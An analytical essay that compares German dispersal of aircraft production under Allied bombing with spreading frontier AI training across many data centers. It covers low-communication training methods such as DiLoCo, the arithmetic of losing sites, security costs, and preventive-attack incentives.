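Before the war, German planners prepared for bombing by putting new aircraft plants in open country and limiting most buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant was a group of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. Dr. Frydag, an industrialist who headed the committee that coordinated aircraft production, estimated that this layout made a plant 20 to 25 percent less efficient than one large building.

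A few companies went further on their own. After British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941, the president of Focke-Wulf moved much of its production to four towns farther east. In 1942 the Air Ministry completed a plan to disperse the whole industry, but the high command disliked its defensive character and manufacturers thought it wasteful, and it was not carried out for almost two years.

The raids of 1943 persuaded Germany to disperse its aircraft industry. The German air force accepted 725 Messerschmitt 109 fighters in July and only 357 in December, though bad flying weather explains part of the drop. The Allies struck much harder in the last week of February 1944, and that month the German government ordered the whole industry to disperse. A new emergency body, the Fighter Staff, planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, about 300 of which existed when the war ended.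 Engine makers spread from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. Companies moved their machines into textile mills and car barns and usually sent their own workers too.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey compared the output in German records with what Allied intelligence had estimated during the war.

| Average per month | All aircraft, actual | All aircraft, Allied estimate | Single-engine fighters, actual | Single-engine fighters, Allied estimate |
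|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1943 | 1,985 | 2,030 | 753 | 595 |
| Second half of 1943 | 2,172 | 2,115 | 851 | 645 |
| First half of 1944 | 2,811 | 1,870 | 1,581 | 655 |

Germany built 39,807 aircraft in 1944, which implies an average of about 3,800 a month in the second half of the year. Monthly output more than doubled between February and July, when bombing of the aircraft industry was heaviest.

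Dispersal did not cause this increase. Before 1944 most aircraft plants had worked a single shift, so Germany had at least twice the capacity it was using. The government had ordered large production increases in August and October 1943, and the raids that autumn had mostly hit final assembly, leaving a surplus of finished parts. The Fighter Staff turned those parts into aircraft. It imposed a 72-hour week, handed out extra meat and cognac, and threatened to send managers to the Dachau concentration camp.

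Dispersal protected the new output, mainly by hiding it. Allied intelligence about the industry was reasonably good until the end of 1943, but afterwards analysts lost track of many plants and underestimated fighter production by more than half. Small wooden factories in forests, with green roofs under the treetops, were the best hidden. In one at Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people built sections of jet fighters. Allied fighters destroyed many finished jets along the nearby highway, but nobody found the exact location of any forest factory.

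### What the moves cost

Germany built 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. The Survey estimates that it would have built about 18,000 more without the bombing, so it lost about a quarter of its potential output. The Survey attributes roughly half of the loss to the destruction of plants and half to dispersal and the inefficient operations that followed. On those figures, dispersal reduced output by about 9,000 aircraft, or about an eighth of the potential total.

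The estimate is the gap between official plans and actual output, so it depends on how realistic the plans were. Frydag said the industry could have met them if it had been left alone, but he had helped draw them up. The Survey adds that the loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal. This suggests dispersal saved at least as much output as it lost, but its advantage over staying put may have been small.

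The dispersed plants needed about 20 percent more workers, by Frydag's estimate, because each site had to have its own inspectors, clerks and people to move materials. These support workers rose from a little over 40 percent of the workforce to over 50 percent. That is consistent with his estimate, since a plant with 60 people building aircraft needs 100 workers in all if 40 percent are support staff, and 120 if half are.

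Each small plant also needed its own jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, and Germany didn't have enough toolmakers to build them. The Survey gives this as one reason production fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944. The aircraft and engine maker Junkers spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on dispersal.

Dispersal went worst for the engine maker BMW. It decided in March 1944 to move production from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace and finished the move in September, as Allied armies were approaching. It then had to bring everything back, which took until November. BMW lost more engines to the moves than to all the earlier bombing.

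Dispersal made it harder to keep parts uniform. Companies circulated master tools among their plants so that parts would fit together, but this became difficult as transport worsened. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, complained that landing gear wheels did not always match. Even so, the Survey found no conclusive evidence that production faults reduced aircraft performance by more than 5 to 10 percent.

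### Railways, oil and the plants that could not move

The US Strategic Bombing Survey concludes that, in the end, "dispersal defeated itself." After dispersal, a company that had made whole aircraft in one place made the sections at sites that could be several hundred miles apart, and trains carried them to final assembly. This dependence on trains gave Allied bombers a new way to stop production. Aircraft output began to lag only in the autumn of 1944, when aircraft plants were no longer a priority target but raids on rail yards and bridges had disrupted transport. The small plants were still making parts, but many of the parts could not reach an assembly line.

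Alfred Mierzejewski's *The Collapse of the German War Economy* (1988) also attributes the collapse to the failure of the railways. He argues that attacks on the yards where workers sorted freight cars into trains stopped the Ruhr's coal from reaching the rest of the country, so factories, power stations and the trains themselves ran short of fuel.

Germany made nearly all its aviation fuel from coal in a small number of large synthetic plants. It could not easily disperse this production because each plant's pipes, furnaces and pressure vessels formed a single connected system. The Allies began attacking the plants in force in May 1944, and production of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September.

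At Leuna, the largest of the oil plants, several thousand workers restored partial production about ten days after the first raid. Between that raid and the end of the war, bombers dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on Leuna in 22 raids, and the plant averaged 9 percent of its capacity. The Survey reports that as many as 350,000 people worked on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the oil industry. The outcome differed from Schweinfurt mostly because the Allies kept attacking, whereas they had given the bearing plants, which also recovered quickly, time to do so.

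The fuel shortage reduced the value of the aircraft that dispersal had saved. By June 1944 the German air force in France had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Allied landings, despite record production. The Survey could not fully explain where the new fighters went. It suggested that some never flew for lack of fuel or pilots, that Allied aircraft destroyed others on the ground, and that officials may have inflated the production figures.

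### Underground factories

As transport failed, German planners tried to bring production back together in mines, tunnels and giant concrete bunkers that bombs could not reach, but most of these projects came too late.

The best-known underground factory was Mittelwerk, near Nordhausen in central Germany, which made V-2 rockets. The German government chose the site after British bombers attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943. Although the main tunnels already existed as a fuel store, rocket production did not begin until February 1944, and the plant was not ready for full-time work until August. Allied bombers never attacked it directly. The Survey thought a raid could have had only a temporary effect, although the plant drew its electricity from power stations about 10 miles away.

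Protecting factories this way relied on slave labor, and many prisoners died. The Survey counted about 6,000 slave laborers among the workers on the V-weapons, and described conditions at their camp as intolerable and the death rate as high. It also wrote that the tunnels needed only minor changes, without mentioning that prisoners had extended them. During the first winter the SS made those prisoners live underground, and thousands died. Historians estimate that about 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camp and its satellites, and that roughly a third died. Prisoners from Dachau's satellite camps worked on the two largest bunker factories, which were only half finished when the war ended.

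Other companies found that underground plants still depended on outside services. Daimler-Benz moved part of its engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg in 1944, planning for 7,000 workers and 2,500 machine tools. It intended to build an underground power source and a separate water supply, but finished neither. Damp air damaged the tools, and raids on local power stations repeatedly cut the electricity. In March 1945, bombers aiming at a railway bridge damaged the power cables, the main water plant and the access road, but did no serious harm inside the mine. The managers concluded that an underground factory without its own power, water and foundry was "a hopeless undertaking."

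Messerschmitt compared an underground factory with one hidden in a forest. The forest factory took two months to build, as planned. The underground factory was unfinished after ten months, with 60 percent of its intended production space, and cost about eight times as much per planned square foot. However, it lost no working time to air raids, while the forest factory lost 50 hours a month.

### Britain prepared early, Japan moved late

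In 1936, four years before the heavy bombing, Britain's Air Ministry began paying for "shadow factories", new plants that car makers would run for the aircraft industry. They were meant mainly to increase output, but they also protected it by providing a second source. A large shadow factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, delivered its first Spitfire fighters in June 1940. That September, German bombers wrecked the original Spitfire works in Southampton. The manufacturer then scattered the work among garages, laundries and bus depots across southern England, while Castle Bromwich kept building Spitfires.

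In the early scheme's first group of engine factories, each car maker produced only some of the parts, so losing one plant could have delayed every engine. Adding sites made the group safer only once several of them could do the same job. Britain's success is an imperfect test of dispersal, because Germany dropped far fewer bombs on Britain than the Allies dropped on Germany, and British trains kept running.

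Japan did not disperse its factories until bombing had begun. American B-29s first attacked the navy's Twenty-First Air Depot, an aircraft plant on the island of Kyushu, on July 7, 1944, and did no damage. A second raid on October 25 did heavy damage, so the depot dispersed in a hurry while it was also switching to newer aircraft. It never again built more than eight aircraft in a month, and it stopped making engines.

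Most other Japanese aircraft makers also began to disperse in earnest only after the raids started. In 1946 the Survey's team in Japan estimated that bomb damage and the dispersal it forced had together cut aircraft engine capacity by 75 percent and airframe capacity by 60 percent. The blockade was also cutting off aluminum ore, so Japan would probably have built fewer aircraft even if every plant had stayed where it was. The comparison with Britain therefore suggests early preparation helps, but can't show how much.

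### Where historians disagree

The main dispute is over how much bombing limited German war production before the autumn of 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that British raids on cities had not substantially affected it by then. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), a former member of the Survey team recalls that the destruction of Hamburg's shops and restaurants freed their workers for the shipyards. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) argues instead that British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms production for months by disrupting supplies of steel and parts.

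If Tooze is right, rising output in 1944 is weak evidence that German industry could adapt to anything, because output might have risen much earlier without the bombing. His argument also suggests the Ruhr was a more important target than any single arms industry, because factories all over Germany depended on it, including dispersed ones.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1962 that planners who looked for one vital product underestimated how easily an economy finds substitutes. His argument fits the way German manufacturers took bearings out of airframes, but it doesn't fit oil well, because Germany had no other fuel for its aircraft.

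Accounts also differ on why production rose. The Survey stresses spare capacity and the backlog of parts. The economic historians Lutz Budrass, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb (2010) put more weight on years of learning and on companies' growing use of outside suppliers. Dispersal plays a minor role in both accounts, so the output of 1944 doesn't prove that scattering factories makes them more productive.

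### How far the analogy carries to AI compute

Workers can move chips, as they could machine tools. Yandex says it moved three supercomputers after Ukraine's strikes in October 2026. But chips are less robust. German machine tools often survived under tons of debris, while fire destroyed the motors and control equipment attached to them. A server rack is electrical equipment throughout, so the wartime finding that machines outlast buildings may not hold for chips.

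Power and cooling make the analogy even weaker. An aircraft maker could resume assembly in almost any large building because the work needed few fixed installations, but a data hall needs a substation and a cooling plant before it can run any chips. Germany split its 27 main aircraft plants into about 300. Splitting a gigawatt campus in the same proportion would produce 11 sites of about 90 megawatts, each larger than most ordinary data centers. An AI campus therefore has more in common with Leuna than with a fighter factory. Its operators might restart it quickly after an attack, but they couldn't easily move it, and an attacker could strike again.

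German companies had also been running single shifts, so before a move they could add a second shift and stockpile parts. AI developers can't do this, because training clusters already run day and night and computing can't be stockpiled. A developer loses a day of computing for each day its chips are packed up, although checkpoints preserve earlier work.

AI training sites exchange model updates over optical fiber, which doesn't need the coal and locomotives that moved aircraft parts between dispersed factories. Traffic can also often take another route when a cable fails. Dispersed computing should therefore be less fragile than dispersed manufacturing in this respect, provided the sites can work together on one model.

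For AI sites, the electricity supply is the closer counterpart to the railways. The Survey remarked that if bombing could cause a complete power failure, the condition of the factories would hardly matter. Eleven AI sites on the same regional grid, or with generators that burn gas from the same pipeline, could all lose power at once. Dispersal protects them much less from an attack on the shared grid or pipeline than from a strike on one campus.

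Bombing accuracy has changed the most since the war. Only about 20 percent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, according to the Survey. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, about one bomb in 5,000 landed within 30 feet of it, as modern guided weapons usually do. A small factory was safe in 1944 partly because bombers would probably miss it, but a small data center today is safe only if the attacker can't find it, can't get a weapon through or doesn't have enough weapons for all the sites. Spreading capacity over more sites still helps, because the attacker has to locate, reach and damage each one.

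Delays also matter more for AI. Germany could absorb months of disruption because the war lasted years. A move underground set Junkers' engine production back by three months, and a developer in a close race might not recover from a similar delay. An adversary might therefore gain by forcing a developer to move, even if it never hit the new sites. The Survey thought Allied bombing would have been worthwhile even if it had only forced the aircraft industry to disperse.

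A developer that chooses several sites before building, as Britain did with its shadow factories, avoids having to move but still pays for duplicate equipment and staff. Frydag's figure of a 20 to 25 percent loss of efficiency came from plants that only divided their work among separate buildings on the same site.

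## Can frontier training be spread across many sites?

Developers have trained leading AI models across more than one data center, though they rarely say how far apart the sites were. With the usual method, every site takes part in every step, so spreading out a training run makes it easier to interrupt. Newer methods let a run continue after it loses a site, but public tests have used models far smaller than the leading ones.

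### Why ordinary training keeps chips close together

In an ordinary training run, developers use a method called data parallelism, in which each group of chips has its own copy of the model. After every step, the groups average their results, called gradients, to keep the copies identical. Each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model.

Each group also has to divide its copy among many chips, because the weights of a frontier model don't fit on one. Those chips exchange data many times in each step, so they need extremely fast links. When developers spread a run over several sites, they usually keep each group at one site and send only the gradients between sites.

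Even that can be slow. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each number in the gradient takes up two bytes. Each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the chips take 10 seconds to compute a step, they spend 94 percent of their time waiting. If the sites exchange results only once every 100 steps, the chips compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 160, an overhead of 16 percent.

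Companies could shorten this delay by laying much faster links. *Multicluster training*, a collection of technical notes, quotes a Microsoft executive saying that the company's network between AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits a second. At that speed, the gradient would take 0.04 seconds to send. Even on the slower link, sending each number in four bits instead of sixteen would cut the 160 seconds to 40, and sites can keep computing while the data travels. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

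Other omissions make the example too optimistic. If ten sites sent everything through one hub, the hub's link would have to carry ten times as much as each site's link. More importantly, 100 training steps that the sites take separately may improve the model less than 100 they take together, because their copies of the model drift apart.

### DiLoCo, step by step

Most recent low-communication training builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe it as two nested processes, an inner one at each site and an outer one that combines the sites' work.

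1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. A second optimizer averages the differences and treats the average as if it were one large gradient.
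5. Every site replaces its copy with the result and starts the next round.

Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00, and one site lowers it to 0.90 and another to 0.80. The average reduction is 0.15, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. The second optimizer also uses momentum, carrying over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds tends to fall further. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best.

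In their main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model did slightly better on unseen text than one trained the ordinary way with the same amount of data and computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. But the largest model they tested had 400 million weights, 1/2,500 of the trillion in the example above.

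### How much quality is lost as sites are added

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCo to train models of nine sizes, with up to eight copies of each model exchanging results every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the loss (error on held-out text) was than after ordinary training on the same amount of data. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

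| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Adding copies made the result worse, but the penalty shrank as models grew, which is encouraging for frontier training because its models are much larger. The trend is less clear among the largest models tested. With four copies, the penalty was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion weights, 0.18 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. The rise at 10 billion may be because the researchers predicted the best training settings for the two largest sizes from smaller models instead of searching for them.

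A 1 percent difference in loss is significant because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. By the study's formula for ordinary training, the 1.1 percent gap with eight copies at 2.4 billion weights is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute. The gap with four copies at 10 billion weights is equivalent to wasting about 6 percent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger penalty from the same data, with a move from one site to eight equivalent to cutting the compute by a third.

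Splitting a training run across eight sites might waste between a fifth and a third of their computing power, about the same proportion that German planners expected to lose when they divided an aircraft plant among separate buildings. The loss could be smaller at frontier scale, but nobody has published a test that large. Most of the evidence in favor of splitting training comes from Google's own researchers.

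Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 671 billion weights. Ordinary training needed about 690 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while training that exchanged results only every 100 steps needed 72.

### Letting a run lose a site

The basic method sends everything at once, so the links sit idle for most of a round and then must carry a burst. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into pieces, which the sites exchange at staggered times while they keep computing. Combined with four-bit compression, this needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training, according to Epoch AI.

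Streaming still makes the sites wait for one another, so if one stops, the others can't complete the exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this exchange brittle when sites are slow or fail briefly. Its method replaces the exact average with gradual mixing among the sites, which brings their copies of the model closer together without making them identical. The method closely matched DiLoCo in some tests, but the largest models tested had only about a billion weights.

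*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method in which each site trains without pausing to wait for the others. A central program called the synchronizer collects pieces of the model from whichever sites report. It needs only a minimum number of sites, called a quorum, which the team usually set at one. It averages the pieces, giving more weight to sites that processed more data. A site that has been away for long copies the current model from another site before it rejoins.

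The quorum alone lowered the model's quality when the team mixed chips of different speeds. The model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6, when the synchronizer waited for all eight sites, to 25.7, when it proceeded as soon as one reported. Letting the synchronizer wait briefly for late sites, in time that would otherwise go unused, restored the score to 37.0 while the chips kept working.

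The team then simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds. An ordinary run that stops for every failure would do useful work 27 percent of the time. A run that can continue on just the healthy chips would do so 58 percent of the time, and one split into eight decoupled groups, 88 percent. Douillard's (2026) announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with the 58 percent would.

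Those figures describe brief failures of individual chips, and the experiments used at most a few thousand real chips. An attack that removes a whole site for months is different, though according to the announcement, training continued after the team deliberately took entire groups of chips offline. An attacker could also target the synchronizer, but it runs on a small number of ordinary processors, so an operator could probably keep a spare at another site.

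Quality held up reasonably well. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for one trained the ordinary way. After further training for practical use, it scored lower than the ordinary model on a knowledge test and much higher on a mathematics test, so the differences may be noise. The paper also cites a 2025 result from Acker and colleagues, whose own variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

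In the longest-range test, which was more realistic, Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronized training over the same kind of link.

### Training over the public internet

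Several start-ups have shown that the approach works without a large company's network. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers that ran independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. This overhead of 18 percent is close to the 16 percent in the example above. Epoch AI judges that INTELLECT-1 would score about as well as a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute.

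Nous Research trained a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience over the internet. Pluralis trained an 8-billion-weight model by dividing it among the computers, so that none held all of it. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-weight model.

The largest completed training run over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch calculates that the compute used in internet projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips.

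A national project would not have that problem, since it would already own the chips. It would also be easier to run, because one owner can choose its hardware and doesn't have to worry about strangers submitting bad results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" for training at distant sites under one central coordinator, which would describe a national project better than a volunteer network. The internet projects matter to a national project mainly because they show how little bandwidth a training run can work with.

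### Private links between campuses

The companies that train frontier models have mostly kept ordinary synchronized training and built faster links instead. Google has done this longest. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that outsiders don't know how many sites took part or how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says Google split the work for Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. *Multicluster training* says OpenAI has confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

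Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is a newer example, due to reach about a gigawatt and a million chips. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a separate network layer that joins the buildings and says that Meta used the first phase to train its Muse Wonder models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) also credits the cluster with making the Muse family possible. Training across buildings in one town protects a run against a fire in one of them, but a single attack could still hit them all.

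Microsoft has connected training sites over the longest distance. Its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, and a dedicated network connects them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an executive describes "a network of sites" supporting one job. These statements explain the network's purpose, but a finished frontier model trained across both campuses would be stronger evidence that frontier training can be spread across sites.

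Nvidia has tested synchronized training of a model with 340 billion weights between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Suppliers are now building equipment for this kind of training. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report from a supercomputing conference in late 2026, says that links between campuses are only beginning to arrive and that delay and congestion still limit them.

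### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

The most detailed public plan for dispersed frontier training is a calculation by Epoch AI. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring connects the sites. The run would use about 100 times as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch assumes a very large model, with 72 trillion weights, to test the design under difficult conditions.

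Each step would take about five seconds of computing. To keep the delay under 5 percent, the sites would have to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. Epoch finds that links of 6 petabits a second would allow an exchange in about 220 milliseconds, of which 24 are travel time. Those links would have 60,000 times the capacity of the one in the example above and 30 times that of a modern transatlantic cable.

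Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers without their chips. At worst, a 100-day run would take five days longer. Even so, Epoch expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 gigawatts, because extra links can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and a developer needs permits in many places. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs much more communication.

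Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that by 2030 a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts and a distributed network 2 to 45 gigawatts. Power shortages may therefore push American developers to disperse whether or not they worry about attack. But the average site in Epoch's plan would still draw more than 400 megawatts, and a site that large is easy to see from space.

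The table compares how far each approach has got.

| Approach | Largest public example | Can a site drop out without stopping the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized, several buildings or data centers | Frontier models from Google, OpenAI and Meta | No |
| Synchronized, 1,000 km apart | Nvidia's test with 340 billion weights | No |
| Synchronized, 23 sites | Epoch's calculation | No |
| Low-communication, four US regions | Google's model of 12 billion weights | Yes |
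| Low-communication, public internet | Start-ups' models of tens of billions of weights | Depends on the design |

Developers have shown that they can combine data centers for training at full scale, but only at small scale that training can continue after losing one. A project that disperses to survive an attack needs to do both at full scale.

### The arithmetic of losing sites

Suppose that in a war each site has a 50 percent chance of being knocked out, independently of the others. A project loses half its capacity on average whether it keeps all its chips at one site or divides the same chips among ten. But the chance of losing everything falls from 50 percent with one site to about 0.1 percent (0.5¹⁰) with ten.

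If the run needs all ten sites, however, dispersal raises the chance of an interruption from 50 to 99.9 percent, because the chance that every site survives is 0.1 percent. Dispersal still raises the risk when attacks are unlikely to succeed. At a 5 percent risk per site, a run that needs all ten has a 40 percent chance of an interruption, eight times the risk at a single site.

| Design, at 50% risk per site | Chance that too few sites survive |
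|---|---|
| One site | 50% |
| Ten sites, run needs all of them | 99.9% |
| Ten sites, run needs at least five | 38% |
| Ten sites, run needs at least three | 5% |
| Ten sites, run needs at least one | 0.1% |

If a training method can tolerate losing a site, an attacker has to destroy most of the network to halt the run. Otherwise, the attacker can halt it by hitting the least protected site or cutting its cables.

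In ordinary training each site holds a complete copy of the model, so after losing one site the operators can restart on the remaining nine from the last checkpoint. The halt might last only hours if they have prepared for this, but otherwise they may have to rewrite software and reroute cables during a war. An attacker who strikes repeatedly, as Iran did in Bahrain, could also force several restarts.

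A training run can survive an attack and still finish too late. If a 100-day run loses five of its ten sites on day 50, the remaining half of the work takes at least 100 more days instead of 50. If only one site survives, it takes 500 days, and a project in a race has probably lost. For such a project, the third and fourth rows matter more than the last.

The calculation also assumes that the sites fail independently, which an enemy would try to prevent. Suppose one event, such as a successful attack on a shared grid, has a 20 percent chance of disabling all ten sites, and that otherwise each site has a 37.5 percent chance of being lost. Each site's overall risk is still 50 percent, but the chance of losing all ten is now 20 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Putting sites on separate grids, with separate fuel supplies and cable routes, could therefore help more than doubling the number of sites.

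The 50 percent would also change. An enemy with a limited number of missiles would have to divide them among ten targets, which lowers the risk to each, but the defenders would also have to divide their interceptors.

### What dispersal costs in security

Ten sites need ten perimeters, each with its own guards, sensors, spare transformers and repair crews. The equipment for a smaller site costs less, but much of the expense, such as round-the-clock staffing, doesn't shrink in proportion. Ten local workforces also give a spy more technicians and contractors to recruit.

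Duplicated weights are the more serious problem. A site that can keep training without the others must hold the whole model, so DiLoCo puts a complete copy at every site, where it could be stolen. If, hypothetically, local staff and machines created a 1 percent chance of theft at each site in a year, ten sites would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one theft. Bringing the total back to 1 percent would require cutting the risk at each site to about 0.1 percent.

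That calculation covers only risks that depend on location, not theft through a hacked account. The project could also divide the model among sites, as Pluralis does, so that a thief at one site gets only a fragment. But the run would then need every fragment, so losing a site could halt it unless another site held the same part. Dividing the model would therefore give up some protection against bombs in return for protection against theft.

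The network between sites adds vulnerabilities. Encryption should stop someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but the machines at each end have to decrypt it, and a flaw in them could let an attacker move from one site to all the others. Training also averages updates from every site into a shared model, so a saboteur at the least secure site could send in corrupted ones. Engineers can check updates before merging them, though this takes time and effort.

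Nobody can guard thousands of kilometers of fiber, so an enemy could cut it in many places. A synchronized run would stop until the operator found another route of similar capacity. A low-communication run might continue over ordinary internet lines. The trillion-weight update from the example, compressed to four bits per weight, would take 800 seconds to send at 5 gigabits a second, which fits within the 1,000 seconds of computing between exchanges. This assumes that the sites can use old results for most of each round without making the model worse, which researchers haven't shown for a model of this size.

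### Work that divides more easily

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing but needs little communication, because distant sites can each work on different problems and send back short results.

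In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites don't need the latest weights. They generate attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five updates old, so new weights can travel while they work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used attempts from more than 800 computers to improve a model of 32 billion weights, and Epoch AI reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. At that ratio, a project could scatter 80 percent of its chips to generate attempts and keep 20 percent together for training. An enemy would then aim at the 20 percent, but that is a smaller installation to defend or duplicate. Prime Intellect ran the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the approach at frontier scale.

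Epoch AI expects much of the compute at a 10-gigawatt scale to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, which would leave a smaller share of the chips in need of tight links. Serving users is even easier to divide, because any site with a copy of the weights can do it alone. Spreading any of this work across sites increases the risk of theft as much as spreading pretraining does. Epoch AI also warns that a new training method could favor a single campus again.

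## Does a visible concentration of compute invite a preventive attack?

Concentrating compute at one visible site probably makes a preventive attack more tempting, mainly because the attack would be more likely to succeed. But a rival also needs a reason to attack that outweighs the consequences. Few leaders would see enough reason to attack a nuclear-armed country unless they believed that AI was about to give it decisive power.

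### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preventive attacks from preemptive ones, which respond to an attack that seems imminent. A state that attacks preventively fears what its rival will be able to do later. It could build up its own strength instead, but then, as Military Strategy Magazine points out, its safety would depend on its rival's decisions.

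Shifting power can cause a war even between governments that would both prefer peace. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Levy credits this "commitment problem" to work by James Fearon in 1995 and Robert Powell in 2006.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declining state and a growing rival are quarreling over something worth 10 a year for ten years. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side would lose 10 in the war, so it expects 60. By next year, its chance of winning will fall to 30 percent and only 90 will be left to fight over. It could then expect 17 from a war, and the rival would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's 10 to keep the peace, waiting would bring the declining state only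 27.

Both states would be better off with a deal that gave the declining state 65 over the ten years, because a war would leave the rising state only 20. But the rising state can't transfer 65 in the first year, and it would have no reason to continue the transfers afterwards.

Slow change is less dangerous. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 67 percent and stayed there, the same concession in the first year would make waiting worth 60.3, slightly more than war. The theory therefore predicts preventive war when power is about to shift far and fast. The main dispute is whether AI will shift it that way.

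### A rule for the attacker

Under a simple rule, an attacker should strike if the chance that the project is truly threatening, times the chance that the attack works, times the harm avoided, is greater than the cost of attacking.

Suppose a threatening project would do 100 units of harm, and attacking it would do 15 through retaliation, lost lives and damaged reputation. A rival that sees one huge campus thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the project is threatening and a 70 percent chance that a strike would stop it. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28, which is more than 15, so the rival attacks.

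Now suppose the same compute is spread across ten sites, each with the same 70 percent chance of being lost to a strike, and the project can continue on any three. To stop it, the attacker has to destroy at least eight, and the chance of that is only 38 percent. The sites also look like ordinary cloud data centers, so the rival is less suspicious.

| Invented case | Chance it is threatening | Chance the attack works | Expected benefit | Attack at a cost of 15? |
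|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visible campus | 40% | 70% | 28 | Yes |
| Ten openly declared sites | 20% | 38% | 8 | No |
| Ten secret sites that the rival discovers | 60% | 38% | 23 | Yes |
| One campus open to foreign inspectors | 10% | 70% | 7 | No |

Concentrating compute makes an attack more likely to succeed because the attacker needs to hit only one place. It can also make a rival more likely to see the project as threatening, because pooling compute looks like a bid for dominance.

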